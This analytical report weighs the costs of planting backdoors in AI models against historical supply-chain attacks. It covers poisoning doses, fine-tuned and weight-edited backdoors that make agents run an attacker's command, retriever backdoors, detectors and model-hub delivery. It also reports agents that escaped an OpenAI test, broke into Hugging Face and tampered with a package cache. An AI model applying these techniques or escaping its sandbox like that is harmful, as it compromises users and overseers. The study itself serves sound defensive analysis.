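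Some points remain in dispute. Frutiger said in 2020 that he had known about the operation all along and had left by choice. Miller, following the CIA's history, writes that the Reagan administration passed intelligence from Argentina's machines to Britain during the Falklands War, but Crypto Museum says that the NSA refused to help and that the Dutch navy showed the British how to break the ciphers. The figures on yield come from histories shaped by the operation's architects, who, Miller warns, had reason to present it as a triumph.

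### Dual_EC_DRBG

Dual_EC_DRBG generates the unpredictable numbers that software uses to make encryption keys. Anyone who can predict those numbers can work out the keys. The generator depends on two fixed constants, and whoever chooses them can keep secret a relation between them that only they can use to predict the output. That weakness would be more exclusive than Crypto AG's, which customers and several other countries' code-breakers found for themselves.

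The generator was one of several in a NIST standard. According to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, people have suspected since 2007 that it contained an NSA backdoor. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer, wrote that year that the generator's weakness could only be described as a backdoor. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, strengthened the suspicion. NIST recalled the standard that September, and RSA, the security company that had made the generator a default in its BSAFE software, told customers to stop using it, as Menn (2013) reported for Reuters.

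RSA was the only major company to make the generator its default, and it accepted $10 million from the NSA to spread it through BSAFE, according to Menn's *Insight into the NSA's Weakening of Crypto Standards*. His report relied on two sources who knew the contract, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Received $10 Million from the NSA to Make Flawed Crypto*. The payment was more than a third of the revenue of the division that made BSAFE, which was $27.5 million according to Tom's Guide's *NSA Paid RSA $10 Million to Use Flawed Security Standard*.

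RSA disputes this account. In a statement quoted in Schneier on Security's *NSA Spying*, the company "categorically" denied making a secret contract to include a generator it knew was flawed. It said it chose the default in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in efforts to strengthen encryption. Tom's Guide dates the choice to 2006. The denial does not rule out a payment for a generator that RSA believed was sound.

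The generator was therefore RSA's default for seven to nine years, and Schneier's warning was public for about six of them. An unproven suspicion was apparently not enough to get it removed. The largest gap in these accounts is the yield, since none of them reports any message that the NSA read because of the generator, so it is impossible to say whether the $10 million was well spent.

### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

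The other two attackers wanted the same kind of reach and got it by tampering with ordinary code. SolarWinds sells Orion, which companies and government departments use to monitor their networks. The first known malicious Orion update went out in March 2020 and the last in June, according to Duo's *Broad Cyber Espionage Campaign Follows Supply Chain Attack on SolarWinds*. SolarWinds acknowledged the tampering on 13 December, so the attackers had about nine months before anyone exposed them publicly. The whole operation must have taken longer, since they first had to get into SolarWinds and prepare the malware.

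Krebs on Security (2020) reported that about 33,000 customers used Orion and that SolarWinds estimated fewer than 18,000 of them may have installed a malicious version. An adoption rate of up to 55% is very high for malware, and it was possible because people install updates from a supplier they already trust.

The attackers exploited far fewer victims. SolarWinds' chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, put the number at about 100 companies and a dozen government agencies, according to WHYY. Microsoft, Intel and Cisco were among the companies. This is about 0.6% of 18,000. The attackers probably chose the victims they wanted and ignored the rest. Ramakrishna attributed the low number to the fact that a customer had to install the update and have a network connected to the internet, but it is hard to believe that more than 99% of those who installed it had no internet connection.

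If so, the value of reach is easy to overstate. The other 17,900 or so customers brought the attackers nothing, and each was another place where someone might notice the malware. Five days before SolarWinds' disclosure, FireEye, a company that investigates break-ins, announced that it had been broken into itself, and its analysts traced the campaign to the Orion updates. An attacker with a backdoor in a popular model would face a similar problem, although the backdoor would stay inactive for users who never encountered the trigger.

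The XZ Utils attack took longer and achieved less. XZ Utils is a free compression library that many Linux systems use, and Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces the attack from October 2021, when somebody using the name Jia Tan began submitting small, harmless improvements. In 2022 other accounts, probably fakes, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand over the project. One did so after he had written that long-term mental health problems were limiting his work. By the end of that year, Jia Tan could change the code directly.

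The first release with the backdoor came out on 24 February 2024, almost 28 months after the first patch. On systems that loaded the library into SSH, the standard tool for remote login, the backdoor let the attacker run any command without logging in.

Andres Freund, a software developer, discovered the backdoor 33 days later. He had noticed that SSH logins were using a lot of processor time and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors, as he explained in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024). By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, and openSUSE Tumbleweed, a version of Linux that takes new releases continuously. According to TechTarget, it had not reached the main enterprise versions. There is no good count of the machines exposed. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, written soon after the discovery,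 concluded that Freund had probably caught the backdoor before anyone could exploit it. After more than two years of work, the attacker had a backdoor that lasted about five weeks and, it seems, claimed no victims.

Even without Freund, the backdoor might not have lasted. Five days after the release, a developer proposed that systemd, the software that starts and manages services on many Linux systems, should stop loading the compression library automatically. He was only trimming unnecessary dependencies, but the change would have cut the backdoor off from SSH. The project accepted it on 5 March, and Jia Tan then had to get the tampered version into the major Linux distributions before the change reached them. The engineers who strengthened Crypto AG's ciphers caused the NSA similar trouble. A developer who retrains a backdoored model for ordinary reasons could also disable its backdoor.

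Jia Tan also disabled a check for a Linux security feature by putting a small typing error into a test program. Anyone who spotted the error could have thought it was accidental, so sabotage in ordinary code can pass for a mistake, as a neural backdoor can. However, Freund noticed the malicious code because it took extra time to run. A neural backdoor would have the advantage of adding no such delay, because a backdoored network does the same number of multiplications and additions as a clean one with the same architecture.

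### What the attackers paid for

Patient attackers value upstream compromise enough that, in these four cases, they spent years or millions of dollars to get a weakness into something their victims would install themselves. But much of that effort went into getting the weakened product adopted. The CIA and BND bought a company that governments already trusted, then helped it keep its customers with bribes and smear campaigns against competitors. The NSA reportedly paid one company $10 million to set as its default a generator that was already in a public standard. Jia Tan spent more than two years becoming someone whose code people would accept.

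A state that wanted to do the same with a neural network would face the same expense. Weight edits like those of Hong and colleagues may make the backdoor itself cheap, but the state gains nothing from a doctored model until somebody uses it.

Crypto AG is the best precedent for a neural backdoor, because the weakness in its products was part of how they worked and looked like poor design when customers found it. A company that secretly served an intelligence agency could likewise explain a backdoored model's odd behaviour as a design flaw, apologise, and send out a retrained version with a new backdoor. An outsider who had slipped a tampered file into another company's product could not do this, because that company would issue the correction. This advantage therefore belongs mainly to attackers who own the supplier or have people inside it.

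The case is also a reason to infer less from the lack of confirmed neural backdoors. Crypto AG's customers, employees and the press voiced suspicions for decades, but proof came only 50 years after the purchase, when journalists obtained the agencies' own histories. If a state had been running a similar operation with a model for the past few years, there might well be no public proof yet.

None of this shows that such attackers would prefer a neural network as the carrier, and nobody used one in any of the four cases. Crypto AG and Dual_EC_DRBG are no evidence either way, because the agencies wanted to read encrypted messages and so had to weaken the encryption. The attackers behind SolarWinds and XZ Utils had more choice, and they chose code even though Gu and colleagues had published *BadNets* years before either group released anything malicious. But they wanted to get into other people's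 machines, which code could do directly, and when they were planning, in 2021 or earlier, very few organisations had a model that could run commands.

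## What it costs to make a working backdoor

The CIA and the attacker behind XZ Utils put substantial resources into getting their products adopted. Neural backdoor researchers have mostly measured the cost of making a backdoor, which has fallen considerably since Raff and colleagues called poisoning unrealistic in 2023.

The cost depends mainly on whether the attacker can reach only the public web, the finished weights, or the data for *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples.

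### The $60 estimate

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known estimate of what it costs to poison web data. For about $60, an attacker could have taken control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public dataset of captioned images. The dataset contains captions and web addresses, and its users download the images from those addresses. Some of the domain names had expired, so an attacker could buy them and serve different images.

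If the dataset has 400 million images, as its name suggests, $60 would have bought 40,000 of them at 0.15 cents each. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% of the images in each of the ten datasets studied, and 0.79% in the most exposed. The attacker would have needed little skill and no inside knowledge, since the lists were public.

However, the $60 covers only getting images into the dataset. Carlini and colleagues based their claim that 0.01% is often enough to plant a backdoor on earlier experiments in which the attacker could change the captions as well as the images, but the owner of an expired domain can change only the images. The estimate is also out of date, because six of the ten datasets have adopted the integrity checks that the researchers recommended, which let a downloader detect whether an image has changed since the list was compiled.

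### 250 documents and a gibberish payload

Even a small percentage of a language model's training data is a large amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a percentage is the right measure of how much poisoned data an attack needs. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The larger models got more clean data, as they would in practice. The 13-billion-parameter models were trained on 260 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words), more than 20 times as many as in the standard run for the smallest models.

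The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but at none with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for a standard 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor was about equally strong across model sizes, whereas it should have been much weaker in the largest models if success depended on the percentage of poisoned data.

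The backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. They chose this payload because they could measure it without first training the model to follow instructions. They scored each attack by how much harder the output was to predict, token by token, once they added the trigger. An increase of 50 meant visibly damaged text, and the successful attacks exceeded 200. Few attackers would pay much for a model that produces gibberish on command, except perhaps to put a competitor's service out of action.

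The same pattern held for two other payloads. One made a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. The other, planted by fine-tuning, made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. The number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the fine-tuning attack worked, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

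The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant or agent. The backdoor that made a model switch to German slowly faded when they trained the model on more clean data. They also warned that a more complicated payload, such as a harmful action by an agent, might need more poisoned data.

### A command that survives post-training

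In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a payload that a criminal might want. Their backdoored agent issues a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. Because the attacker can change the script at any time, the agent only has to produce one short, fixed command, whatever the attacker later decides to do on the user's machine.

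The study trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, with up to 0.1% of it replaced by poisoned text. Each model then went through clean post-training in three stages: worked examples, human preferences about safety, and practice on command-line tasks graded by a program. The hypothetical attacker contributes documents to the web text but knows nothing about the model's design, the post-training, or the format in which the agent will receive its instructions.

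One trigger was a string of ten unusual punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to get into the agent's input. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which users at Anthropic might type while working. After post-training, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the prompts with such a path, but on 10.5% of the prompts with the punctuation. In a single try, the figures were 50.9% and 1.8%.

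Hu and colleagues count 32 tries because an agent with many users will encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker may need only one success. That is reasonable for a criminal who will take any victim, but too generous for one who needs a particular agent to obey on a particular day.

More tries also help less than one might expect. In the best of the runs with the rare string, the agent produced the command in 3.96% of tries. If that chance had been the same for every prompt, the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 tries would have been

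1 − (1 − 0.0396)³² ≈ 73%

The real share was 20.0%, so the backdoor worked repeatedly on a minority of prompts and hardly ever on the rest. If the victim writes a prompt on which it hardly ever works, the attacker gains little by waiting for another try.

The difference between the two triggers is hard to interpret because the researchers tested them on different tasks. The prompts with a file path were setup requests, where downloading and running a script is fairly natural. The prompts with the rare string were chores such as checking files and logs, and the researchers had removed any that involved downloading or installing. Models trained without poison never produced the attacker's command on either set, so the poison was responsible. But the reported checks on the poisoned agents used ordinary command-line tasks and the chores without their trigger, not the same setup requests with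 a different path. That test would show how much of the 92.7% is due to the path and how much to the kind of request.

The poisoned agents looked normal on the clean tasks that were tested. They never produced the command in answers to a standard set of command-line requests, and produced it in at most 0.06% of answers to the chores. Average scores on general benchmarks after pretraining were within one percentage point of an unpoisoned model's.

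The backdoor's success depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were written. Earlier work had used documents that imitate a conversation in which the assistant obeys the trigger. With these, the path trigger worked on 3.2% of prompts in the largest model. With documents that stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact, in ordinary prose, it worked on 92.7%. The more effective method is now published, so attackers can read about it for free.

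The victim pays for the training run, so the attacker's costs are small. A commercial language model wrote the roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, which averaged about 200 tokens each and made up 0.1% of the corpus. At an assumed price of $10 per million output tokens, generating them would cost about $1,000.

A careful attacker would also want to do a trial run. Pretraining the 4-billion-parameter model took 4.5 days on 16 Nvidia H200 chips, and post-training brought the total to about 1,830 chip-hours. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the training cost about $5,500.

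An attacker would learn little from a single trial training run. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the path trigger's success rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across three training runs that differed only in their random starting point. The developer will train the real model once, and the attacker cannot control how that run turns out.

### From 100 billion tokens to 15 trillion

Developers of leading models use far more text than this. Carlini and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 500 billion parameters should have 11 trillion tokens of training data. Suppose a developer uses 15 trillion, 150 times as much as Hu and colleagues used and about 58 times the largest corpus in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The number of documents the attacker must poison then depends on whether a backdoor requires a fixed number of them or a fixed share of the corpus.

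| What stays constant | Poisoned tokens needed | Documents needed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of documents, gibberish payload (Souly and colleagues) | 420,000 | 250 |
| Number of documents, command payload (Hu and colleagues) | 100 million | 500,000 |
| Share of the corpus, command payload (Hu and colleagues) | 15 billion | 75 million |

The truth could also lie in between. For the command payload, one can write

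tokens needed = 100 million × 150ᵇ

where *b* is 0 if the count stays constant and 1 if the share does. If *b* were 0.5, the attacker would need about 1.2 billion tokens, or 6 million documents.

Souly and colleagues' results support a value of *b* close to 0 for backdoors that produce gibberish. Their fine-tuning results, though at a much smaller scale, also suggest a value close to 0 for a payload more useful to an attacker.

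Hu and colleagues' main result does not show whether a backdoor's success depends on the amount of poison or on its share of the corpus, because all three of their models read the same 100 billion tokens with the same poison in them. The path trigger's success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest, which suggests that bigger models learn more from the same poison. That is encouraging for an attacker, but the result does not show what happens when the corpus grows too. The researchers chose the 0.1% dose, so it is not a measured minimum.

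Hu and colleagues also ran some smaller doses, once each. In all five runs with 250 documents, the final agent never produced the command, even when the model had 4 billion parameters and the trigger was a file path. This doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues, because it shows only that a command takes more than 250 documents of this kind. Hu and colleagues' documents were also much shorter. Their 250 documents held about 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth of what Souly and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues' run with 2,500 documents comes closest to that length, and in it the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts in the largest model.

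A proper test would hold the number of poisoned documents fixed at a level that works and increase the size of the corpus. The closest to this are three runs with 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string. The trigger worked on 0.6% of prompts in the smallest model (15 billion tokens), 20.8% in the middle one (40 billion) and 0.8% in the largest (100 billion). Whether an attack needs a constant number of poisoned documents or a constant share of the corpus, success should not peak in the middle model. The peak is probably noise, since each model was trained only once and results differed so much between runs.

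For the path trigger in the largest model, 250 documents failed and about 500,000 worked well, but there are no results for amounts in between. The minimum needed could be anywhere in that 2,000-fold range.

A constant count of poisoned documents seems more likely, because it held for three different payloads and in both pretraining and fine-tuning. But for a command that survives post-training, that constant may well be tens or hundreds of thousands of documents. The popular figure of 250 comes from gibberish payloads and is not a reliable estimate for such a command. Developers now often add a phase of high-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows whether poison persists through it.

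The cost of writing the documents would not stop a well-funded attacker under any of these readings. At the assumed price of $10 per million tokens, even 15 billion tokens would cost $150,000, far less than the NSA reportedly paid RSA. Getting 75 million documents past a developer's filters without anyone noticing a pattern is much harder than getting 250 past them.

### Fine-tuning for under $100

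Attackers who fine-tune a model themselves choose the training examples and how often each one appears, and they can keep trying until the backdoor works.

Several people have built working backdoors with little money, data or time. On 16 July 2026, the researcher Katie Paxton-Fear demonstrated a backdoor in an open-weight model that let an attacker run code remotely, using ten training examples and less than $100, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats*, which credits The Register. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports that one person working for the security company produced several backdoored coding models on a single graphics chip, each in between 14 minutes and a few hours. When he asked them to change files in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, every output contained the payload. The models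 behaved normally on everything else he tried. In *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*, Goldberg describes a backdoor triggered by an everyday request, "summarize today's meetings".

These are demonstrations, not controlled experiments, and AISLE has an interest in making the threat look serious. Still, three separate accounts of small budgets or short schedules are hard to dismiss, and the fine-tuning experiments are consistent with them. The attacker's own time probably costs more than the computing. An eight-hour day at an assumed $100 an hour comes to $800, several times Paxton-Fear's whole budget.

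Poisoning somebody else's fine-tuning set is harder, since every extra example is another chance for a reviewer to notice. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) studied how far an attacker can get with very few, well-chosen examples. They planted three backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one to make it refuse harmless requests, one to make it answer with a destructive command, and one to make it agree to harmful requests. They kept the model, the clean data, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples fixed and varied only which examples they used. The success rate ranged from 3% to 80%.

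The choice of examples matters so much because they work together. In the refusal experiment, one method built a set by repeatedly adding whichever example helped most. The backdoor never worked with two examples, but it worked 33% of the time with three and 76% with four. Four copies of the best single example gave 0%. An attacker therefore has to try whole sets instead of ranking the examples and taking the top few, and each trial means fine-tuning a model and testing it.

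Muhamed and colleagues cut the number of trials by training a small model to predict which sets would work, then testing only the sets it ranked highest. After 1,500 trials, the sets they found worked 77% of the time on average across the three backdoors, compared with 24% for sets chosen at random. An attacker who tested 1,500 random sets and kept the best would have reached 56%.

How long 1,500 trials take depends on the size of the model. With a 360-million-parameter model, a trial took about a minute, and about 370 trials, or six hours, were enough to reach 68%. The researchers also attacked the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.5 without access to its weights, through a service that fine-tunes models for its customers. With two poisoned examples among 200 clean ones, random choices gave 16% on average, and 200 trials raised this to 72%.

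The search assumes that the attacker can test on something close to the victim's model and data, but an outsider often cannot. Some of what the attacker learns on a substitute carries over. A predictor trained only on small trials chose sets for larger trials that worked 69% of the time on average, compared with 28% for random choices. Sets optimised for the Llama model also beat random ones on some of nine other models, but on only four of the nine when the payload was the destructive command.

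The training method can also matter. When Muhamed and colleagues doubled the clean data and trained on all of it at every step, their chosen sets completely stopped working. Some runs still reached 71% when they trained on small batches, as developers usually do.

Accidental activation could be a problem for the attacker too. The researchers report that their backdoors went off on fewer than 5% of clean inputs. This limit is loose because users would soon notice an assistant that refused even 1% of harmless requests.

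### Weight edits with Lazarus

Someone who holds a model's finished weights may not need to train it to add a backdoor. Hong and colleagues showed this for small image classifiers, and *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) later showed it for large language models that work as agents. In the latter attack, called Lazarus, the attacker needs write access to the weights but not control of the agent's software, its standing instructions or the machine it runs on.

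Each of the thousands of neurons in a language model's last layer can push the model towards some next tokens and away from others. Some are dormant, meaning that switching them off hardly changes the model's predictions. Zeng and colleagues rewrote a few dormant neurons so that they stay inactive on ordinary inputs, but when the trigger appears, each one pushes the model towards one token of the attacker's command. A seven-token command takes about seven neurons. A command this short is enough for an attacker because it can fetch a much longer script, as in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

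The researchers edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model that Nvidia built for command-line work. With 23 recorded sessions to fit the edit, the model predicted the whole payload in at least 98.8% of triggered test cases, and with 2,405 sessions the figure was 99.7%. Editing six neurons in Qwen3.6-27B was less effective, giving 51.0% with 23 sessions and 83.7% with 2,393. The researchers describe Gemma-4-31B-IT as equally vulnerable, but say that one kind of trigger may need more data or more fitting in that model when sessions are longer. They saw no model produce the payload without the trigger.

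The figure of 23 sessions understates the work, because choosing which neurons to edit had already required other data, and picking the best of 18 settings required a full-sized validation set. The computing is still modest. It consists of running the model and making a few hundred small adjustments to the edited neurons only.

The success rates may also overstate how often a backdoor would work in practice. They measure how often a model predicted a harmless test command at the right point in a recorded session. An agent working freely might take a different path and never reach that point.

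The attacker also has to know something about the victim's software, because each agent program expects commands in its own format. A separate experiment tested whether one edit could make the Qwen model produce a command in whatever format the agent used. The edit succeeded in 74.8% of cases with one program and 26.2% with another, although its training data included both formats. It succeeded in 40.0% of cases with a third program, whose format was not in that data. An attacker who uploads a model for anyone to use therefore cannot count on the success rate he measured in his own tests.

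The edited Qwen models did slightly worse than the original on ordinary tasks, completing 37 of 88 command-line tasks at the first attempt, while the original completed 41. The difference could easily be chance, and a customer who couldn't compare them with the original would have no reason to be suspicious.

According to Zeng and colleagues, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.5, autonomously discovered the central idea of their attack in February 2026 and developed an early version. They also describe this as a targeted use of the tool, so people had directed it at the problem, and they then spent months on the theory, tests and defences. Their account therefore doesn't show that anyone can now get a backdoor just by asking for one. But specialist skill was one of the things that made weight edits expensive, and attackers may increasingly be able to rent that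 skill from AI systems by the hour.

### Detecting a Lazarus edit

An edit this concentrated gives a few neurons weights unlike their neighbours'. Zeng and colleagues used AI agents to help build a detector that looks for such neurons without needing a clean copy of the model. They collected 114 edited models and 103 unedited public ones, trained the detector on 151 of them, and tested it on the remaining 66. It flagged 91.4% of the edited test models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the unedited ones.

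The detector flagged 32 of the 35 edited models and 3 of the 31 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 26%. All the edited models were variants of the same three originals, and the researchers made every one with Lazarus. The test therefore shows that the detector can detect this attack, but not that it would detect a backdoor planted by fine-tuning or a different kind of edit.

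False alarms matter a great deal when few models are bad. If one model in 1,000 on a public site contained such an edit, a scan of 100,000 models at the measured rates would catch about 91 of the 100 edited ones and wrongly flag nearly 9,700 others. The site's staff would have to investigate every flagged model, or they would soon start ignoring the alarms. A company about to deploy a single model could tolerate a false alarm much more easily.

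The researchers also had two AI models inspect each file directly, with a two-hour limit. GPT-6 Astra identified 72.8% of the edited models and wrongly flagged 1.0% of the clean ones, but gave no verdict on almost all of the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 identified 56.1% of the edited models and classified 41.2% as clean. An attacker who used Lazarus as published would therefore face a real chance of discovery if anyone inspected the file. To avoid this, the attacker would have to develop a new method, which would raise costs again.

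### Cheap to make, expensive to deliver

An attacker who controls the model or its fine-tuning can now make a backdoor cheaply, so attackers' preference for cheap methods is a much weaker reason to expect them not to use one.

Getting write access to a company's weights is most of the difficulty. Lazarus is cheap for an attacker who already has that access, but Zeng and colleagues do not estimate the cost of getting it. Paxton-Fear's budget of less than $100 likewise covers making the model but not getting anyone to use it. Suppose that access or adoption costs an attacker $500,000. Cutting the cost of making the backdoor from $10,000 to $100 would then reduce the total by only about 2%.

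An attacker saves the least where access is easiest. Anyone can publish a poisoned web page, but the attacker then has to guess how much poison the developer's corpus will need, and cannot test the backdoor until the model is finished. An employee who can edit the final weights can test the backdoor before anyone else sees it, but very few people have that access.

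## How a backdoor reaches the intended victim

Delivery often takes the most resources in a backdoor attack because few people have permission to change a model that others rely on, and they have reasons to guard that permission. An attacker without it has to steal or earn it, persuade victims to choose his own model, or get his examples into someone else's training run.

### Text on the public web

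An attacker who poisons web data needs to control only some web pages, but their text enters the training data only if the developer's crawler finds the pages and the text survives filters that remove duplicates, spam and bad writing. If a fraction *f* of the documents survives, the attacker has to publish 1/*f* times as many as the backdoor needs. Hu and colleagues' command backdoor used about 500,000 documents, so the attacker would have to publish 5 million if one in ten survived. Filters also tend to keep or remove the documents together, since a rule that catches one may catch everything written in the same way.

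An attacker who publishes poisoned pages has little say over which developer collects them. He can choose a more selective trigger, such as a file path containing a company's name, which will mostly appear on that company's machines. But he may wait months for the finished model, and he cannot be sure that the victim will ever use it.

### An unknown uploader on a model hub

An attacker can instead tamper with an open-weight model and publish the result on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Publishing there requires only an account, but the attacker then has to attract users, and most uploaders get almost none.

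Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed the site's download records from June 2020 to August 2025, counting at most one download per user per day. Of 1.88 million models, about 851,000 had at least 200 downloads, and these received 97.6% of all downloads. The 2,875 models that had ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week received 49.6%.

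These shares give a rough estimate of *a*, the chance of adoption. Suppose a company downloads 20 models and chooses each one as the average downloader does.

| Type of model | Average share of downloads per model | Chance that the company downloads a given one | Expected number among 100,000 such companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 downloads | 1 in 43 million | 1 in 2.1 million | 0.05 |
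| 200 or more, but never in a weekly top 200 | 1 in 1.8 million | 1 in 88,000 | 1 |
| In a weekly top 200 at some point | 1 in 5,800 | 1 in 290 | 344 |

A bank is probably warier of unknown uploaders than a hobbyist is, so the first two rows may overstate the attacker's chances of reaching the most valuable victims. Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use. *The ATOM Report* (2026) notes that bots and automated tests inflate the counts, while a large company that downloads a model once and runs it everywhere counts only once. But it also found that all the available usage data correlated strongly with downloads, so the estimate should be good enough to distinguish one company in 290 from one in two million.

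An attacker who promotes his model can make it more popular than the average upload. *Learning From the Best* (2026) studied 66,909 models on the site and found that the length of a model's documentation and its number of code examples were among the best predictors of popularity. Predictions based on the full set of features ranked a popular model above an unpopular one about 86% of the time. A language model can write long documentation in minutes, but this may not help much, because organisations that already have users probably also write better documentation.

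Borrowing a famous name seems to work much better. In May 2026, a repository impersonating OpenAI reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list and had 244,000 downloads, according to CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026). Some of those downloads probably didn't come from real users, but even if only 1% did, that would be 2,440 victims. More than half of the models on the site never reach 200 downloads.

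The fake repository delivered a program that steals passwords, not a neural backdoor. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer, an AI security company, reported it. Quick removal is less of a problem for malware that steals passwords as soon as it runs than for a backdoor that waits for a trigger, which works only if victims keep the model. Anyone who hears that the publisher was fake will probably delete the model, even if nobody ever finds the backdoor. Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found* relays advice to check the publisher's account history and compare the address with the organisation's official page, steps that would expose most impostors.

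### Choosing victims with a specialised model

An attacker can also offer a model that a particular group needs. *DisarmRAG* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes this route for retrievers, the models that find documents for a language model to use in its answer. The paper reports that third parties have published at least 355 fine-tuned versions of one popular retriever, bge-m3, and 67 versions compressed to run on smaller machines. A Korean version has more than 85,000 downloads. A version for Spanish legal documents would mostly attract people who work with Spanish law, so this route gives the attacker some choice of victim.

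Dai and colleagues built a backdoor by editing a retriever, the model that finds documents for a language model to read. When a user asks a question the attacker has chosen, the retriever returns an instruction telling the language model to trust the documents it receives. Documents planted by the attacker then supply a false answer. This worked more than 90% of the time. Earlier attacks using only planted documents succeeded 82.3% of the time on average, but only 22.3% when the language model had instructions to check what it read.

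The edited retriever therefore adds roughly 68 percentage points, but only at companies that adopt it. If one company in 88,000 adopts it, the attacker would do better to plant more documents than to edit the retriever. He also has to get his documents into the collection that the same company's retriever searches. Dai and colleagues use download figures to argue that companies could adopt such a retriever, but they did not test how many would.

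### Trusted publishers and repackagers

An attacker who can alter a model that people already trust does not have to attract users himself. Longpre and colleagues' figures suggest that he might not need to attack the original developer either. Three groups that mostly publish other people's models converted into more convenient formats, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, received over 22% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. The total share for modified copies is higher, since this figure leaves out fine-tuned versions and smaller repackagers.

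The largest of the three, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of those downloads. If an attacker could alter every model it publishes, the chance that a company gets at least one of them in five downloads would be

1 − (1 − 0.164)⁵ ≈ 59%

This assumes the five choices are independent, but they are not. A company whose staff use LM Studio, a program for running models on one's own computer, will probably download from this publisher repeatedly, while another company may never do so. The result still shows how much more an attacker gains from a trusted publisher's whole collection than from an upload of his own.

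If the attacker knows that the victim uses a certain model, *a* depends mainly on whether the victim will download that model again. Some companies keep a local copy and never download the public model again, so later changes to it cannot reach them. Others run software that fetches the model automatically, and they may receive the altered version within hours. A model publisher whose users rarely update would give an attacker much less than SolarWinds did.

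An attacker who tampers with the original model can also reach people who never download it, because repackagers may pass the backdoor on in their converted copies, though they will probably leave out any malicious program. If the developer later corrects the model, the copies stay online until each repackager replaces them.

### Stolen accounts and altered storage

To change a trusted model from outside, an attacker needs access to its publisher's account, the system that builds its releases, or the storage that holds its weights. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Microsoft warns that any of the three could provide the access needed for the Lazarus attack its researchers demonstrated, but it has not seen attackers use the technique. An attacker who changes the weights in one company's storage can target that company.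 If he changes a public model, he reaches everyone who downloads it and has to rely on the trigger to single out his intended victims.

A breach in July 2026 shows that intruders can get into Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when agents escaped the test environment and broke into the platform to look for material that would help them with the test. No human attacker chose the target, so the case is not evidence of what criminals or states prefer to target.

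OpenAI described the intrusion in a technical report that August. On 10 July an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and confirmed that their accounts could write to the platform. The next day, agents uploaded malicious datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal passwords and then run commands. They eventually ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to administrator-level control across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

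The agents could write to the 14 accounts, although OpenAI does not say whose accounts they were or whether anyone used the models in them. The agents also changed one of Hugging Face's private source-code repositories. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* traces the repository access to a compromised GitHub App, an automated account connected to the company's code. The agents proposed merging their change into the main code, but it never reached a release or the live site.

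Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face has reported that the agents could change the weights of a widely used model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). It also checked its published packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) and found them clean, though it was still assessing the damage at the time. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that the absence of an unauthorised package does not show that the agents lacked write access. The agents wanted test material and had no use for a backdoored model, so the lack of tampering is weak evidence of what a different intruder could have done with the same access.

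The agents also attacked OpenAI's own network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 stored secrets there. During the attack, they tampered with the software that keeps local copies of packages, making it store their own container image under a trusted image's name. Any system that requested the trusted image could then have received theirs, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did. An attacker could swap a model's weights in the same way and, as with the image, the swap would have no effect until a machine fetched the altered file.

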